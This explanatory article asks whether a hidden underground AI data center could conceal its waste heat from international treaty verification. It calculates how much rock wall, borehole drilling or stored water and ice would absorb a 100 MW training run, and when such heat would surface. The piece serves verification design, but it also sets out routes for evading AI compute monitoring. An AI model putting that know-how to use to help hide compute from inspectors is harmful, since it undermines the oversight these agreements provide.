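# Can an underground AI data center hide its waste heat?

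## Why does a hidden data center have a heat problem?

A data center is a building, or a cluster of buildings, full of computers and the equipment that powers and cools them. The largest now train and run AI systems, and some use as much electricity as a city. Almost all of that electricity turns into heat, so a data center's thermal load, the rate at which it produces heat in megawatts (MW), nearly equals its electricity use. Putting the computers underground hides them from cameras but does not reduce the thermal load. The heat still has to go into a heat sink, which is the rock, ice, groundwater, river, sea or air that finally receives it.

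Whether that heat would reveal a buried site matters most to people who design international limits on AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. It would also ban keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents (the computing capacity of 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips) together outside monitored facilities. Inspectors can enforce such rules only on chips they know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviewed eight such proposals and concluded that finding hidden capacity is the part of verification most likely to fail as the limits get tighter.

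### How the heat gets out

A processor computes by switching billions of transistors, and each switch pushes a little charge through a resistance, which warms up. The machine doesn't lift a load or make a product that stores the energy, and the results leave as light in optical fibers, at only milliwatts per fiber. The World Economic Forum (2026) therefore gives the rule of thumb that nearly every watt a chip consumes becomes waste heat. Power supplies, pumps and lighting add heat too, so the total depends on the whole facility's electricity use, not just the chips'.

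*What you need to know about AI data centers*, an explainer from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks large AI sites, describes how a series of fluids usually carries heat away from the chips. A liquid coolant runs through metal plates mounted on the chips, leaves the rack and passes its heat to water. The water flows out of the computer rooms to a chiller, which works like a refrigerator. In one common design, the chiller moves the heat into a second loop of water that runs to a cooling tower, where some of the water evaporates and cools the rest. In the other, fans pull outside air over the chiller's coils and no water evaporates. A footnote mentions a third option, discharging the hot water into a river, which can harm wildlife and which the US Clean Water Act regulates. This is a form of once-through cooling, in which the site takes in water, warms it and discharges it without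 using a tower.

AI data centers need all this plumbing because their hardware is so dense. One standard Nvidia rack, a little over 2 metres tall and about half a square metre in cross-section, holds 72 chips and draws more than 100 kilowatts, while racks in other data centers commonly draw about 10. Epoch AI argues that at that density, blowing air out through the sides of the building is no longer enough, and the cooling equipment has to stand outdoors where it can release hot air or vapor. An underground site can copy every stage of the cooling chain except this outdoor release.

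The heat also leaves at a low temperature, which makes it harder to deal with. Chips slow down or fail if they get much hotter than boiling water, and each heat exchanger can pass heat only to a cooler fluid. As a result, the water that carries the heat away is usually around 30 to 50 °C. A heat pump can raise the temperature, but the electricity it uses also becomes heat. The operator can't turn much of the heat back into power either. Even a perfect engine working between water at 50 °C and surroundings at 15 °C would convert only about 11% of it, and a real engine would convert much less.

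Low temperature means large volumes. The heat that a stream of water carries per second is

heat flow = 4.18 MJ per m³ per K × flow in m³/s × ΔT

where ΔT is the temperature rise, in kelvin (K), that the water undergoes. Carrying 100 MW with a rise of 10 K takes about 2.4 cubic metres of water every second. If the water may warm by only 5 K, the flow doubles. Air is far worse, since a cubic metre of it holds roughly 3,500 times less heat than a cubic metre of water for the same rise, so the same job takes more than 8,000 cubic metres of air per second.

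A real building shows similar proportions. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes one at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, with seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The permit lists a nominal flow of 144,480 gallons per minute for the towers, or about 9 cubic metres per second, which corresponds to about 210 MW of cooling. This is a maximum, well above the 79 MW of computing equipment that Epoch AI estimates for each building on the site. Even at 210 MW, the water warms by only 5 or 6 K on each pass. The Omaha system recirculates its water between the building and the towers. A once-through system with the same capacity and temperature rise would need as much new water as a small river carries, about 9 cubic metres every second.

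### 100 MW for 100 days

A fixed example makes it possible to compare heat sinks. The reference case is a thermal load of 100 MW that lasts for 100 days, roughly the length of a big training run:

100 × 10^6 W × 8.64 × 10^6 s = 8.64 × 10^14 joules

or 240 gigawatt-hours. A site of this size was unusual not long ago. Pilz and Heim (2023), in *Compute at Scale*, estimated that the world had between 110 and 225 data centers above 100 MW. It is no longer near the top of the range: by Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, a page of site estimates updated in September 2026, the computing equipment at Omaha alone accounts for 237 MW.

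How much AI training does that much heat represent? Suppose each H100-equivalent accounts for 1 kilowatt of the site's load, so that 100 MW runs 100,000 of them. Scher and colleagues take an H100 to perform 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Training never keeps the chips fully busy, so suppose also that the run achieves 40% of that peak. Then

100,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 s ≈ 3.4 × 10^26 operations

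which is about two thirds of the 5 × 10^26 that Epoch AI gives for Grok 4, a model that xAI released in 2025.

The least secure of these assumptions is probably that each H100 needs one kilowatt, the round figure Koopmanschap and Barten use. Actual H100s need more. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) estimates that 100,000 H100s need 70 MW for the chips alone and about 150 MW with the rest of the servers and the network, with 200 MW as a plausible high end for denser hardware. On those numbers, 100 MW supports only half to two thirds as much computing. There is also an error in the other direction, since Epoch AI believes that most frontier training runs now use 8-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 works twice as fast. For H100s, the figure of 3 × 10^26 is therefore accurate to within a factor of about two.

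For newer chips it is too low, and increasingly so. The five Omaha buildings, two of them not yet built, make a neat comparison because Epoch AI assigns each the same 79 MW of computing equipment:

| Omaha building | In operation | H100-equivalents added | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 40,000 | 510 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 48,000 | 610 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 111,000 | 1,400 |
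| 4 | January 2028 (projection) | 304,000 | 3,800 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projection) | 401,000 | 5,100 |

These figures are estimates, because Epoch AI infers the chip types from what Google is likely to have had available. It also counts H100-equivalents by 8-bit speed, while the treaty draft uses 16-bit speed. Still, it is hard to doubt that the same computing capacity is requiring less power. If the fifth building performs as projected, computing equipment equivalent to 100,000 H100s will need about 20 MW, instead of the 100 MW in the reference case. If a treaty capped operations and never revised the cap, a violator would have less heat to hide every year.

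Even with today's assumptions, a run at the strict limit of 10^24 operations in the draft by Scher and colleagues produces very little heat. It is about 1/340 of the reference case, and spread over the same 100 days it needs some 290 H100-equivalents and 0.3 MW. This is consistent with the draft's table, in which 100 H100-equivalents at full use reach the limit in about 117 days. Koopmanschap and Barten note that 100 H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre container whose cooling units look like those on any shop or office, so the whole violation would fit in three containers and would not need to be underground.

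Other proposals set much higher limits. The strict limits that Koopmanschap and Barten list include one of 10^25 operations and two of 10^27, which on the same assumptions come to about 3 MW and 290 MW over 100 days. Heat is therefore a serious obstacle to secretly training a frontier model or breaking one of the looser limits, but barely an obstacle to breaking the tightest one, even without splitting the work among several small sites.

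### Can anyone hide a site this large?

Published opinions differ, partly because they address different questions. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) considers national technical means, which are a state's own satellites and other remote sensors that can check a treaty without the other side's help. It calls infrared imaging particularly promising because the heat of computing hardware is "difficult to mask". But its list of evasion techniques includes putting the data center underground and pumping its heat into a large body of water, and it does not work out whether either would succeed.

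Epoch AI, which has the most practical experience of finding data centers, says in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) that "it's hard to hide the massive chillers". Its analysts identify a site from above by its combination of cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. They then count the cooling units and measure the fans to estimate how much power the computers use. Epoch AI reports that where it had another figure to check against, its estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure. As of December 3, 2026, its database covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity.

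That is strong evidence about companies that aren't hiding. Epoch AI usually learns of a site from an announcement, a news story or a permit before it checks satellite pictures. It reports that Amazon's standard data center buildings are an exception, with no obvious fans outside but room for tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI expects that design to become less viable as racks get denser. The method also depends on outdoor equipment, which an underground operator would try to avoid.

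Koopmanschap and Barten come closest to stating the limits. They find that, without deliberate concealment, sites above about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, are mostly detectable, chiefly by satellite. They reason that a 10 MW data center needs cooling towers or large chiller plants. A cooling tower stands out because the building may cover only 2,000 square metres, and few buildings that small have one. A 1 MW data center can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket. The direct evidence for the 10 MW threshold is thin. It comes from one image classifier, by Joshua Clymer, which detected every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed the four below. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the threshold rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

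The paper's conclusions are much less certain for sites that someone is trying to hide. It says hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents "cannot be ruled out", though concealing one at the top of that range would be difficult. Chip sales give only a loose upper bound, because about a million AI chips have no traceable owner, enough for a cluster roughly ten times the size of the reference case. The paper lists active concealment among its limitations, as "under-investigated". That seems right, since the 10 MW line applies to data centers with their cooling equipment in plain view, not to one that sends its heat into an aquifer or a lake.

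Teague and colleagues considered one kind of active concealment, a data center on the seabed. They judged it less likely than an underground site or one disguised as an ordinary industrial building, more because of maintenance and the ships needed for construction than because of heat. They suggest that the land-based sites may be easier to detect once running, but they don't calculate what signature a buried one would produce.

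### A lake in Beijing

The conjecture that comes closest to naming a real site concerns a military complex under construction about 20 miles southwest of Beijing. It covers 1,500 acres and will be about ten times the size of the Pentagon, according to Grey Dynamics' *China's Military Ambition Seen in World's Largest Command Center*, which relies on satellite imagery cited in the press. In the undated post *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Joe Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council think tank, points out that the complex shows signs of underground construction, that its official purpose would explain heavy security, and that it has access to Qinglong Lake. He suggests the lake could cool a data center and mask its heat "to a degree".

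Webster presents this as speculation. He says there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing at the site, and calls his own search preliminary and non-specialist. He adds that a government with such a program would try to conceal the evidence. That is true, but it would apply equally to any military base with a pond, so it is not evidence that this site has a data center.

Cooling with lake water is practical. China Daily's *Lake water tames data center heat* describes a project in Zixing, Hunan province, that uses water at 8 to 13 °C all year. It is more doubtful that a lake would mask the heat. Teague and colleagues estimate that in calm water, where little current carries the heat away, 150 MW would warm a lake's surface by about 0.7 °C, and by more than 2 °C in summer, when the warm upper layer doesn't mix with the cold water below. They think this effectively rules out lakes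 and sheltered inlets for an operator who wants to avoid thermal detection. Their estimate assumes one particular depth and a very slow current, so it doesn't settle the matter for Qinglong Lake, but it does leave the burden of proof on anyone who expects a lake to hide a load of this size.

### Noticing heat and explaining it

If a satellite did find that lake a degree too warm, that would be detection of an anomaly. Attribution means establishing that a data center causes the anomaly, and it takes different evidence. Teague and colleagues make this distinction for sound. The transformers of a seabed data center would hum at 100 or 120 hertz, depending on the local grid, but ships' generators, wind farms and pumping stations hum at those frequencies too, so detecting the hum does little to identify its source. Warm water is no more specific, because factories, sewage works and power plants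 all discharge it.

Finding an ordinary data center and identifying it are nearly the same step, because the chillers that reveal the site also show what it is. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) says that data centers may be hard to tell from other industrial buildings by satellite, and that cooling is a possible key difference. It also suggests that a working data center may stay within a narrow range of temperatures all day, because its chips never stop running. Burial hides the chillers and the warm building but leaves a signature, which is a measurable effect outside the walls, such as warm water or a vapor cloud. The signature may appear some distance from the computers.

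How much this protects the operator depends on whether an agreement lets a suspicious government inspect the site. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, expect satellite and infrared images to be most useful when combined with inspections of suspect sites. An inspector who gets inside could easily identify a data center, since racks and cooling pipes on this scale look like nothing else. If the government has a right to inspect, an unexplained 100 MW of heat would be reason enough to ask for entry, so the operator would have to keep the heat signature too faint to notice. Without that right, the operator could let the heat show, as long as it could plausibly be attributed to another source.

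## How much heat can the surrounding rock absorb?

Rock is the only heat sink that every underground site has. How much it helps depends on how much heat a given volume can hold (its capacity) and how fast heat can enter it. The two are easy to confuse, but they lead to very different estimates of how much heat the rock can absorb.

The capacity is ample. Warming a cubic metre of ordinary rock by 1 K takes about 2.2 megajoules. If the rock may warm by 30 K, the reference case of 100 MW for 100 days needs

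8.64 × 10^14 J ÷ (2.2 × 10^6 J/m³·K × 30 K) ≈ 13 million m³

which is a cube about 236 m on a side. The type of rock makes only a moderate difference. Hart, Tinjum and colleagues (2022), in *Radiators or Reservoirs*, list heat capacities for the ground under one site in Wisconsin that run from 1.44 megajoules for gravel and sand to 2.70 for wet sandstone. Over that range the volume varies between 11 and 20 million cubic metres, and any sizeable hill contains more than that.

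A rise of 30 K is a generous assumption. Shallow rock in a temperate climate is at 10 to 15 °C, so the rise would bring it to 40 to 45 °C, near the top of the usual temperature range for water leaving a data center. The possible rise is smaller at deeper sites, because the natural temperature of rock increases by about 25 K per kilometre of depth.

But the cube holds this much heat only if something delivers it evenly throughout the rock. Heat entering through the faces would take about 300 years to reach the middle.

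### How fast heat enters a wall

In solid rock, heat moves by conduction alone. The rock's thermal diffusivity, α, determines how fast a temperature change spreads. It equals the thermal conductivity k divided by the heat capacity per cubic metre. In a time t, warming spreads roughly √(αt). For a typical hard rock, α is about 1.4 × 10^-6 square metres per second, so warming spreads about 3.5 m in 100 days. Rock much farther away absorbs little heat in that time.

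To find the rate, treat the wall as flat and the rock behind it as endless. Suppose a short pulse of heat, Q joules per square metre, enters the wall. As the pulse soaks into a thicker and thicker layer, the wall's temperature rise falls in proportion to 1/√t:

ΔT = (αQ/k) ÷ √(παt)

Steady heating at q watts per square metre is an unbroken series of such pulses. Adding up what remains of all of them at time t gives

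ΔT = (2q/k) × √(αt/π)

and solving for the heating rate gives

q = (kΔT/2) × √(π/(αt))

Rock with a thermal conductivity (k) of 3 W/m·K can absorb a constant heat flux (q) of about 23 watts per square metre for 100 days before the wall warms by 30 K. At that rate, absorbing 100 MW takes about 4.4 square kilometres of wall. A very large hall or group of halls, with 0.1 square kilometres of rock surface, absorbs only 2.3 MW.

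Both calculations give the same volume of rock. After 100 days, the heat that has passed through each square metre of wall would be enough to warm a 3 m layer of rock by 30 K, and a 3 m layer over 4.4 square kilometres comes to 13 million cubic metres. Because this rock has to be in a thin layer behind the walls, the operator has to excavate a very large area of wall.

The duration of the run affects volume and area differently:

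| 100 MW for | Heat absorbed per m² of flat wall | Wall needed | Rock needed at a 30 K rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 72 W | 1.4 km² | 1.3 million m³ |
| 100 days | 23 W | 4.4 km² | 13 million m³ |
| 1 year | 12 W | 8.3 km² | 48 million m³ |
| 10 years | 3.8 W | 26 km² | 480 million m³ |

The volume of rock needed grows in proportion to the running time, but the wall area grows only with the square root of that time, because heat from a longer run soaks farther into the rock. Shortening the run does not avoid the problem, since even a 10-day run needs more than a square kilometre of wall.

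### What changes the result

A tunnel sheds more heat per square metre than a flat wall because the heat has more rock to spread into as it moves outward. For a tunnel 10 m across, the exact solution for a cylinder gives a rate over 100 days of 29 watts per square metre, about 28% higher than for a flat wall. That is about 920 watts per metre of tunnel, so 100 MW needs about 110 km, provided the tunnels are far enough apart not to warm each other. For a tunnel 3.6 m across, about the size of a London Underground tunnel, the gain per square metre is about 75%, but each metre of tunnel has much less wall, so 100 MW needs more than 200 km.

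The type of rock matters less than its conductivity alone would suggest. For a given temperature rise, q is proportional to the square root of conductivity times heat capacity, so doubling the conductivity adds only 41%. Mortada, Choudhary and Soga (2017), in *Multi-Dimensional Simulation of Underground Subway Spaces Coupled with Geoenergy Systems*, use a conductivity of 1.6 W/m·K for London clay. With their values, the formula gives about 17 watts per square metre for the reference case. Sadokierski and Thiffeault (2007), in *Heat Transfer in Underground Rail Tunnels*, model London's tunnels with a conductivity of only 0.35 W/m·K, which lowers the result to 8 watts per square metre if the heat capacity is the same. Because these estimates for one city differ by a factor of two, there is good reason to measure the ground before relying on any exact figure. With either value, clay absorbs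 less heat than the hard rock in the example.

Better ventilation inside the tunnel wouldn't help much either, because almost all the resistance to heat flow is in the rock. Sadokierski and Thiffeault calculate that moving air transfers 44 watts to each square metre of tunnel wall for every kelvin that the air is warmer than the wall. The air therefore has to be only about half a kelvin warmer to deliver 23 watts per square metre.

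Natural rock also has layers and cracks. Layers don't seriously complicate estimates like these. In *Application of the heat equation to the study of underground temperature* (2024), a numerical model of five soil layers near Paris gave nearly the same temperatures as a single uniform soil with averaged properties. Dry, open fractures slow conduction across them, but water moving through fractures can speed up heat transfer by carrying heat with it. A flow of only about 2 cm a day through each square metre of rock would carry heat as far in 100 days as conduction does. In that case, the real heat sink is an aquifer, which carries the heat wherever its water flows.

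The rock absorbs heat in proportion to the rise in wall temperature. But even if heat pumps doubled that rise to 60 K, the site would still need more than 2 square kilometres of wall.

None of this would let the rock absorb a full 100 MW, but it could absorb the heat from the smallest violations. The walls of about 330 m of 10 m wide tunnel could absorb the 0.3 MW from a run of 10^24 operations. The 3 MW from a run of 10^25 operations would need 3 or 4 km of tunnel.

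### Reaching more rock with boreholes

An operator can drill boreholes instead of excavating more tunnel. A borehole heat exchanger is a narrow hole, usually 100 to 200 m deep, with a loop of pipe in it. Warm water flows down the pipe, loses heat to the rock and comes back cooler. Because the hole is narrow, the heat spreads out in all directions, so each square metre of its surface can pass several times as much heat into the rock as a square metre of tunnel wall.

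The standard approximation treats the hole as an infinitely long line of heat:

ΔT ≈ (q′/4πk) × [ln(4αt/r²) − 0.58]

where q′ is the heating rate per metre and r is the radius of the hole. A typical design figure is 50 watts per metre. For a hole 13 cm across in the same hard rock, that warms the hole's wall by about 12 K in 100 days, or about 14 K with neighbours 6 m away on all sides. This leaves some margin. If the full 30 K were available, and allowing for the resistance of the pipe and its filling, each metre could perhaps take 80 watts.

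Dissipating 100 MW of heat takes 2,000 km of drilling at 50 watts per metre, or about 1,250 km at 80 watts per metre. Either way, the rock volume is no longer a constraint, because holes 6 m apart with a combined length of 2,000 km would reach about 74 million cubic metres of rock and warm it by only 5 K on average.

Nobody appears to have built a field that large. One of the biggest in the world belongs to Epic Systems, a medical records company in Verona, Wisconsin. Hart and colleagues report that it has 6,100 boreholes, up to 152 m deep, and a rated capacity of 42 MW. If every borehole reached full depth, their combined length would be about 930 km and the capacity would be about 45 watts per metre, close to the design figure. The reference case would need roughly 14,500 such boreholes. At the 20-foot spacing given in the Wisconsin Energy Institute's *Using the Earth as a battery*, they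 would cover about half a square kilometre.

Epic's system also cools a data center of 3.5 MW, or 3.5% of the reference case, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Geothermal Heat Pump Case Study* (May 2026). The data center shares the system, which is much older than the case study, with about 40 connected buildings. A page from MIT describes the system as a thermal battery that stores heat from the buildings and the data center in summer and recovers it in winter. Hart and colleagues give its total capacity as 92 MW, including pipe loops in a pond and a quarry lake. More than half of that capacity comes from the pond and lake rather than the boreholes.

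Rated capacity also differs from what the ground absorbs over months and years, which Hart and colleagues measured in one of Epic's four fields. They ran optical fibers down monitoring wells to record the temperature at every metre of depth, then compared the heat the pipes delivered with the heat that stayed in the rock. Monthly average heat flow into the field peaked at 5 to 10 MW each summer, but winter heating drew much of that out again, and the long-run net average was only 1.1 MW. Between May 2015 and late 2021, the field took in a net 320 terajoules. It kept about 120, and the rest must have escaped into the surroundings. In the one well for which the paper maps temperatures in detail, most of the depth warmed by 2 to 4 °C.

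The reference case would put 864 terajoules of heat into the ground in 100 days, 2.7 times as much as this field accumulated in more than six years.

Hart and colleagues conclude that even Epic's field is receiving more heat than it can dissipate, and that it will probably need periodic cooling with surface water. They name three other American fields with the same problem. Ground temperatures also rose steadily at Ball State University and Stockton College, according to *Long-Term Monitoring of a Campus-Scale Geothermal Heat Pump System*. Derek Schnabel, a facility engineer at Epic, explains in an interview for In Business Madison's *Epic embraces geothermal energy* that a data center produces excess heat even on the coldest winter day, which Epic's other buildings can use. Without those buildings, he would be skeptical of the technology for a data center, because the ground would get too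 hot.

That is a strong argument against cooling a data center this way permanently, but a weaker one against doing so for a single training run, because an operator who needs the rock for only 100 days doesn't have to care about its condition in year five. A one-time load is limited mainly by the amount of drilling.

The amount of drilling needed is also falling, as a given amount of computing takes less power. In Google's fifth Omaha building, 100,000 H100-equivalents would draw 20 MW. At 50 watts per metre, that requires 400 km of boreholes, less than half of what Epic already has for heating and cooling offices. Building such a field would be a big and conspicuous project, but rock seems able to absorb the heat from a load of this size.

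### Ground that has been warming for decades

No one has published a case of a 100 MW source heating dry rock for 100 days, so the best tests of the theory come from places where people have warmed the ground for much longer.

The London Underground is the best-known example of tunnels warming the ground around them. Mortada and colleagues give the natural temperature of the clay as 14 °C. The clay next to the deep tunnels has since warmed to between 19 and 26 °C, according to commonly quoted figures. The heat comes mostly from trains, especially their brakes.

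Conduction theory explains the clay's slow decline as a heat sink. For a single tube tunnel in clay with the properties that Mortada and colleagues use, steady heating of about 67 watts per metre of tunnel would warm the wall by 10 K in one year. Over 114 years, only 27 watts per metre would cause the same warming. The clay keeps absorbing heat, but for the same wall temperature rise, it does so at less than half the rate after 114 years as after one.

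Mortada and colleagues tested a much more detailed model of the Central Line. They started with clay at 14 °C, simulated 114 years of operation and compared the results with air temperatures Transport for London measured in 2013. Where they report a mismatch, the model was within about 0.75 °C of the measurements on platforms and 0.5 °C in tunnels. This is good agreement, but it is only indirect evidence about the clay, because air temperatures also depend heavily on the weather.

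Transport for London's review of temperatures from 2013 to 2020 shows that the tunnel air on every London Underground line followed the seasons outside. When the Waterloo & City line stopped running during the pandemic, its air temperature fell markedly and approached that of the shallow lines. If the warm clay around the tunnels had been the main influence on air temperature, the tunnels should have stayed hot for longer.

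Sources disagree about how much of the trains' heat the tunnel walls absorb. A widely repeated figure is 79%, but Sadokierski and Thiffeault cite a model by Ampofo and colleagues in which the walls absorb only 30% and moving air carries away the other 70%. They criticise that model for ignoring how the walls and clay store heat, which means it can't explain why the Underground is warmer in autumn than in spring. The true share probably varies with the season and the age of the line. The Underground has also never relied on clay alone, because its tunnels are open to the outside and every train pushes air through them.

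Chicago's city center puts little heat into the ground. Rotta Loria (2023), in *The silent impact of underground climate change on civil infrastructure*, modelled the Loop, the city's dense downtown, from 1951 onward and checked the results against a network of temperature sensors. Basements, garages and subway tunnels have warmed the soil layers there by an average of 1 to 5 °C, and by more than 15 °C in places. The heat entering the ground peaks at almost 10 watts per square metre of heated surface, but the average is typically below 1. Rotta Loria estimates that the whole district adds about 8 gigawatt-hours of heat to the ground each year.

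The Loop's waste heat averages 0.9 MW, so the reference case of 240 gigawatt-hours equals 30 years of it. The comparison understates how much heat the ground can absorb, because most basements are much less than 30 K warmer than the soil and nobody designed them to lose heat. Still, the heat fluxes are about the size the formula predicts for modest warming over decades.

Engineers design repositories for spent nuclear fuel to work without any cooling, so conduction alone must carry the heat away. In KBS-3, the design Sweden and Finland share, copper canisters sit in holes in the floors of deep tunnels, surrounded by clay that must stay below 100 °C. Each canister may give off up to about 1,700 watts when it is buried. In the Swedish layout, the canisters are about 6 m apart and the tunnels 40 m apart, which gives about 7 watts per square metre of the repository's floor plan.

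The flat-wall formula shows why the designers leave so much space. A level sheet of heat at 7 watts per square metre, half going up and half down, would warm the rock around it by about 60 K in 50 years if its output stayed constant. The real rise is lower because the fuel's heat output falls as it decays, but the rock next to each canister gets hotter than the average. A 100 MW data center at the same density would need 14 square kilometres. A 100-day run could use a much smaller area, since the repository limit allows for centuries of heating. But a permanent site with no other heat sink would have to keep to roughly several watts per square metre.

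### When the heat would reach the surface

Heat moves slowly through rock, which makes rock a poor heat sink but also means it hides heat well. Heat takes roughly L²/α to cross a distance L, where α is the rock's thermal diffusivity. For 100 m of hard rock, that is more than 200 years, though the first measurable warmth arrives after a few decades.

During a 100-day run, the heat stays close to where it entered. On the last day, when the flat wall has warmed by its full 30 K, the rock 3.5 m behind it has warmed by about 11 K, the rock at 10 m by 0.6 K, and the rock at 20 m by less than 0.001 K. If the facility is 100 m down, no thermal sensor could detect the conducted heat at the surface while the computers are running.

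Measurements at Epic support this. Hart and colleagues found that the yearly swing in air temperature penetrates only about 10 m into the ground, even though the swing is far larger than 0.6 K at the surface. The University of Wisconsin Water Resources Institute's *An EPIC Project in Every Sense of the Word* describes a model in which the ground returns to its natural temperature within about 20 m of the edge of the borehole field.

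The heat eventually reaches the surface, but the flow is very weak. If the reference case's heat ended up in a network of tunnels 100 m deep that covers 3 square kilometres, the flow through the surface above would peak about 38 years later, at around 0.04 watts per square metre. That is less than the roughly 0.06 watts per square metre that rises from the Earth's interior almost everywhere. If the operator somehow packed all the heat into the compact 236 m cube, with its top 100 m down, the peak would still come decades after the run and could not exceed about 2 watts per square metre.

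Boreholes drilled from the surface are an exception, because their upper ends are only a metre or two underground. The ground above a field of them could warm by a few tenths of a kelvin during the run. Boreholes drilled outward from deep tunnels would not have this effect.

Because heat moves slowly through rock, it also leaves evidence underground. Unless the operator cooled it with ventilation, the wall of an isolated 10 m tunnel would still be about 5 K warmer than the natural rock one year after a 100-day run, and about 0.7 K warmer after ten years. An inspector with access could detect this with a thermometer in a short hole drilled into the wall, long after the computers were gone. The inspector could also use the readings to estimate roughly how much heat had entered the rock and when, though any other machinery with the same thermal load would leave the same trace.

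## How long could stored water or ice carry the load?

Water can take up heat much faster than rock because pumps can bring cold water to the computers and return it warm as fast as the pipes allow. A site with enough cold water or ice in an underground reservoir can run without releasing warm water, hot air or vapor until the reservoir is warm.

Military engineers developed stores of water or ice during the Cold War so that command centers could keep working through a nuclear attack. The U.S. Army's *UFC 3-410-03FA*, a manual first issued in 1986 as TM 5-855-4, explains that an installation built to withstand nuclear weapons needs its own cooling water inside, because a river, pond or shallow aquifer is vulnerable to attack. In normal times, the installation's cooling towers release its heat to the air. During an attack, when the installation is sealed, or "buttoned up", the tower fans stop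 and the cooling water circulates through the store instead. The engineers had no need to hide the heat, but a secret data center would also need a store large enough to absorb it.

### How big the store has to be

If the stored water may warm by 30 K, the reference case needs

8.64 × 10^14 J ÷ (4.18 × 10^6 J/m³·K × 30 K) ≈ 6.9 million m³

A rule of thumb in the U.S. Army's *Designing Facilities to Resist Nuclear Weapon Effects* (1983) gives 7.2 million cubic metres for the same calculation. Under the manual's assumptions, only 90% of a store's capacity is usable, partly because warm returning water mixes with the cold, and that raises the figure to 8 million. The rock around a long tunnel 20 m wide and 20 m high would lower it by absorbing perhaps a fifth of the heat over 100 days. About 7 million cubic metres is a fair round number.

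Ice takes less space than water because melting a cubic metre of it absorbs about 306 megajoules, 2.4 times as much as warming a cubic metre of water by 30 K. The reference case would melt 2.8 million cubic metres of ice, or 1.9 million if the meltwater then warmed to 40 °C.

Those figures are for solid ice, which is awkward to use because water has to flow evenly over it. Loose pieces fed in at one end of a reservoir float, pack and jam, according to the U.S. Army's 1986 manual, which recommends spreading them with a screw conveyor along the whole length. In experiments with small hollow cylinders of ice, the ice filled only 40 to 50% of the mixture. A store that is half ice and half water, used until it reaches 40 °C, needs about 2.8 million cubic metres.

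A store of 100,000 cubic metres, the volume of about 40 Olympic swimming pools, would last this long:

| 100,000 m³ of | at 10 MW | at 100 MW | at 300 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water, warmed by 30 K | 14.5 days | 35 hours | 12 hours |
| Solid ice, melted | 35 days | 3.5 days | 28 hours |
| Solid ice, melted and warmed to 40 °C | 53 days | 5.3 days | 43 hours |

The main obstacle to building a water store for the whole reference case is digging the space for it. Engineers removed 690,000 tons of rock to build the US command center inside Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, according to Route Fifty's *Computers, bodies warm up DOD's cold mountain* (1998). That is roughly 240,000 cubic metres. The water store would need almost 30 times as much space, equivalent to 17 km of tunnel 20 m wide and 20 m high. An old mine could save much of the digging if it were large and stable enough.

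### What Cold War engineers built and tested

The most useful evidence is a full-scale test from March 1956, described in Peavy and Dill's *Heat Absorbing Capacity of an Underground Reservoir used as a Heat Sink*. The National Bureau of Standards heated a reservoir of 1.5 million gallons (5,700 cubic metres) at a steady 1.8 MW. The water started at 10 °C, and the test ended after 117 hours, just under five days, when the water leaving the reservoir reached 35 °C. By then the average temperature had risen by 28 K, close to the 30 K assumed for the reference case.

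The measured temperatures closely followed a curve that the Bureau had calculated in 1953. Warm water stayed on top, so for the first 52 hours the pumps drew water from the bottom at almost its original temperature. This layering extended the run by about 16 hours. The surrounding rock absorbed about 11% of the heat, which added another 13 hours. Peavy and Dill point out that rock contributes proportionately more at lower heating rates, because it has longer to absorb the heat.

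The reservoir fell 51 hours short of the one-week goal. For those last hours, the plan was to pass the warm water through the equipment once more and dump it into the sewer at 490 gallons a minute, perhaps as hot as 54 °C. The installation would have been safe from an attack on its water supply, but it would have discharged heat into the sewer for the last two days. Peavy and Dill also calculated that keeping a quarter of the reservoir frozen would add 110 hours, enough to meet the goal without the sewer.

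The worked examples in the U.S. Army's 1986 manual are of similar size. In one, a reservoir must absorb about 0.6 MW for 10 days. In another, a reservoir lasts 12 days if it starts as water at 10 °C and 26 days if it starts as a mixture of water and about 40% ice.

Cheyenne Mountain had a larger load. GCN (1998), a magazine about government computing, reported that the complex had 2,250 tons of air conditioning, or 7.9 MW of cooling capacity. C&E Museum's *Pinetree Line Miscellaneous* lists six backup generators of 1.75 MW each, which is consistent with a load of about that size. Wikipedia's *Cheyenne Mountain Complex* says the reservoir used as a heat sink holds 4.5 million gallons, or 17,000 cubic metres.

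With the cooling system at full capacity, that much water would warm by 30 K in about three days, or sooner if the chillers' own heat is included. The real load when sealed was probably lower, because GCN also reported that the complex needed less cooling after desktop computers replaced its mainframes. Route Fifty says the complex had enough food and water to sustain hundreds of people for more than a month. For the heat sink to last a month, the average load would have to stay near 0.8 MW, unless spring water inside the mountain carried away some of the heat.

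Safeguard, a missile-defense system in North Dakota, used the same approach in the 1970s. Its radar and control building could be sealed completely and keep running through an attack, according to the Historic American Engineering Record's *Stanley R. Mickelsen Safeguard Complex, Missile Site Control Building*. A photograph in Murdock's *Power Plant, Gallery 2* (2013) shows the heat sink, an underground cavern through which cooling water circulated while the site was sealed. The caption doesn't give the cavern's volume or how long the heat sink would last.

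| | Heat load | Time sealed | Heat absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army manual's example | 0.6 MW | 10 days | 0.5 TJ |
| Reservoir test, 1956 | 1.8 MW | 5 days | 0.8 TJ |
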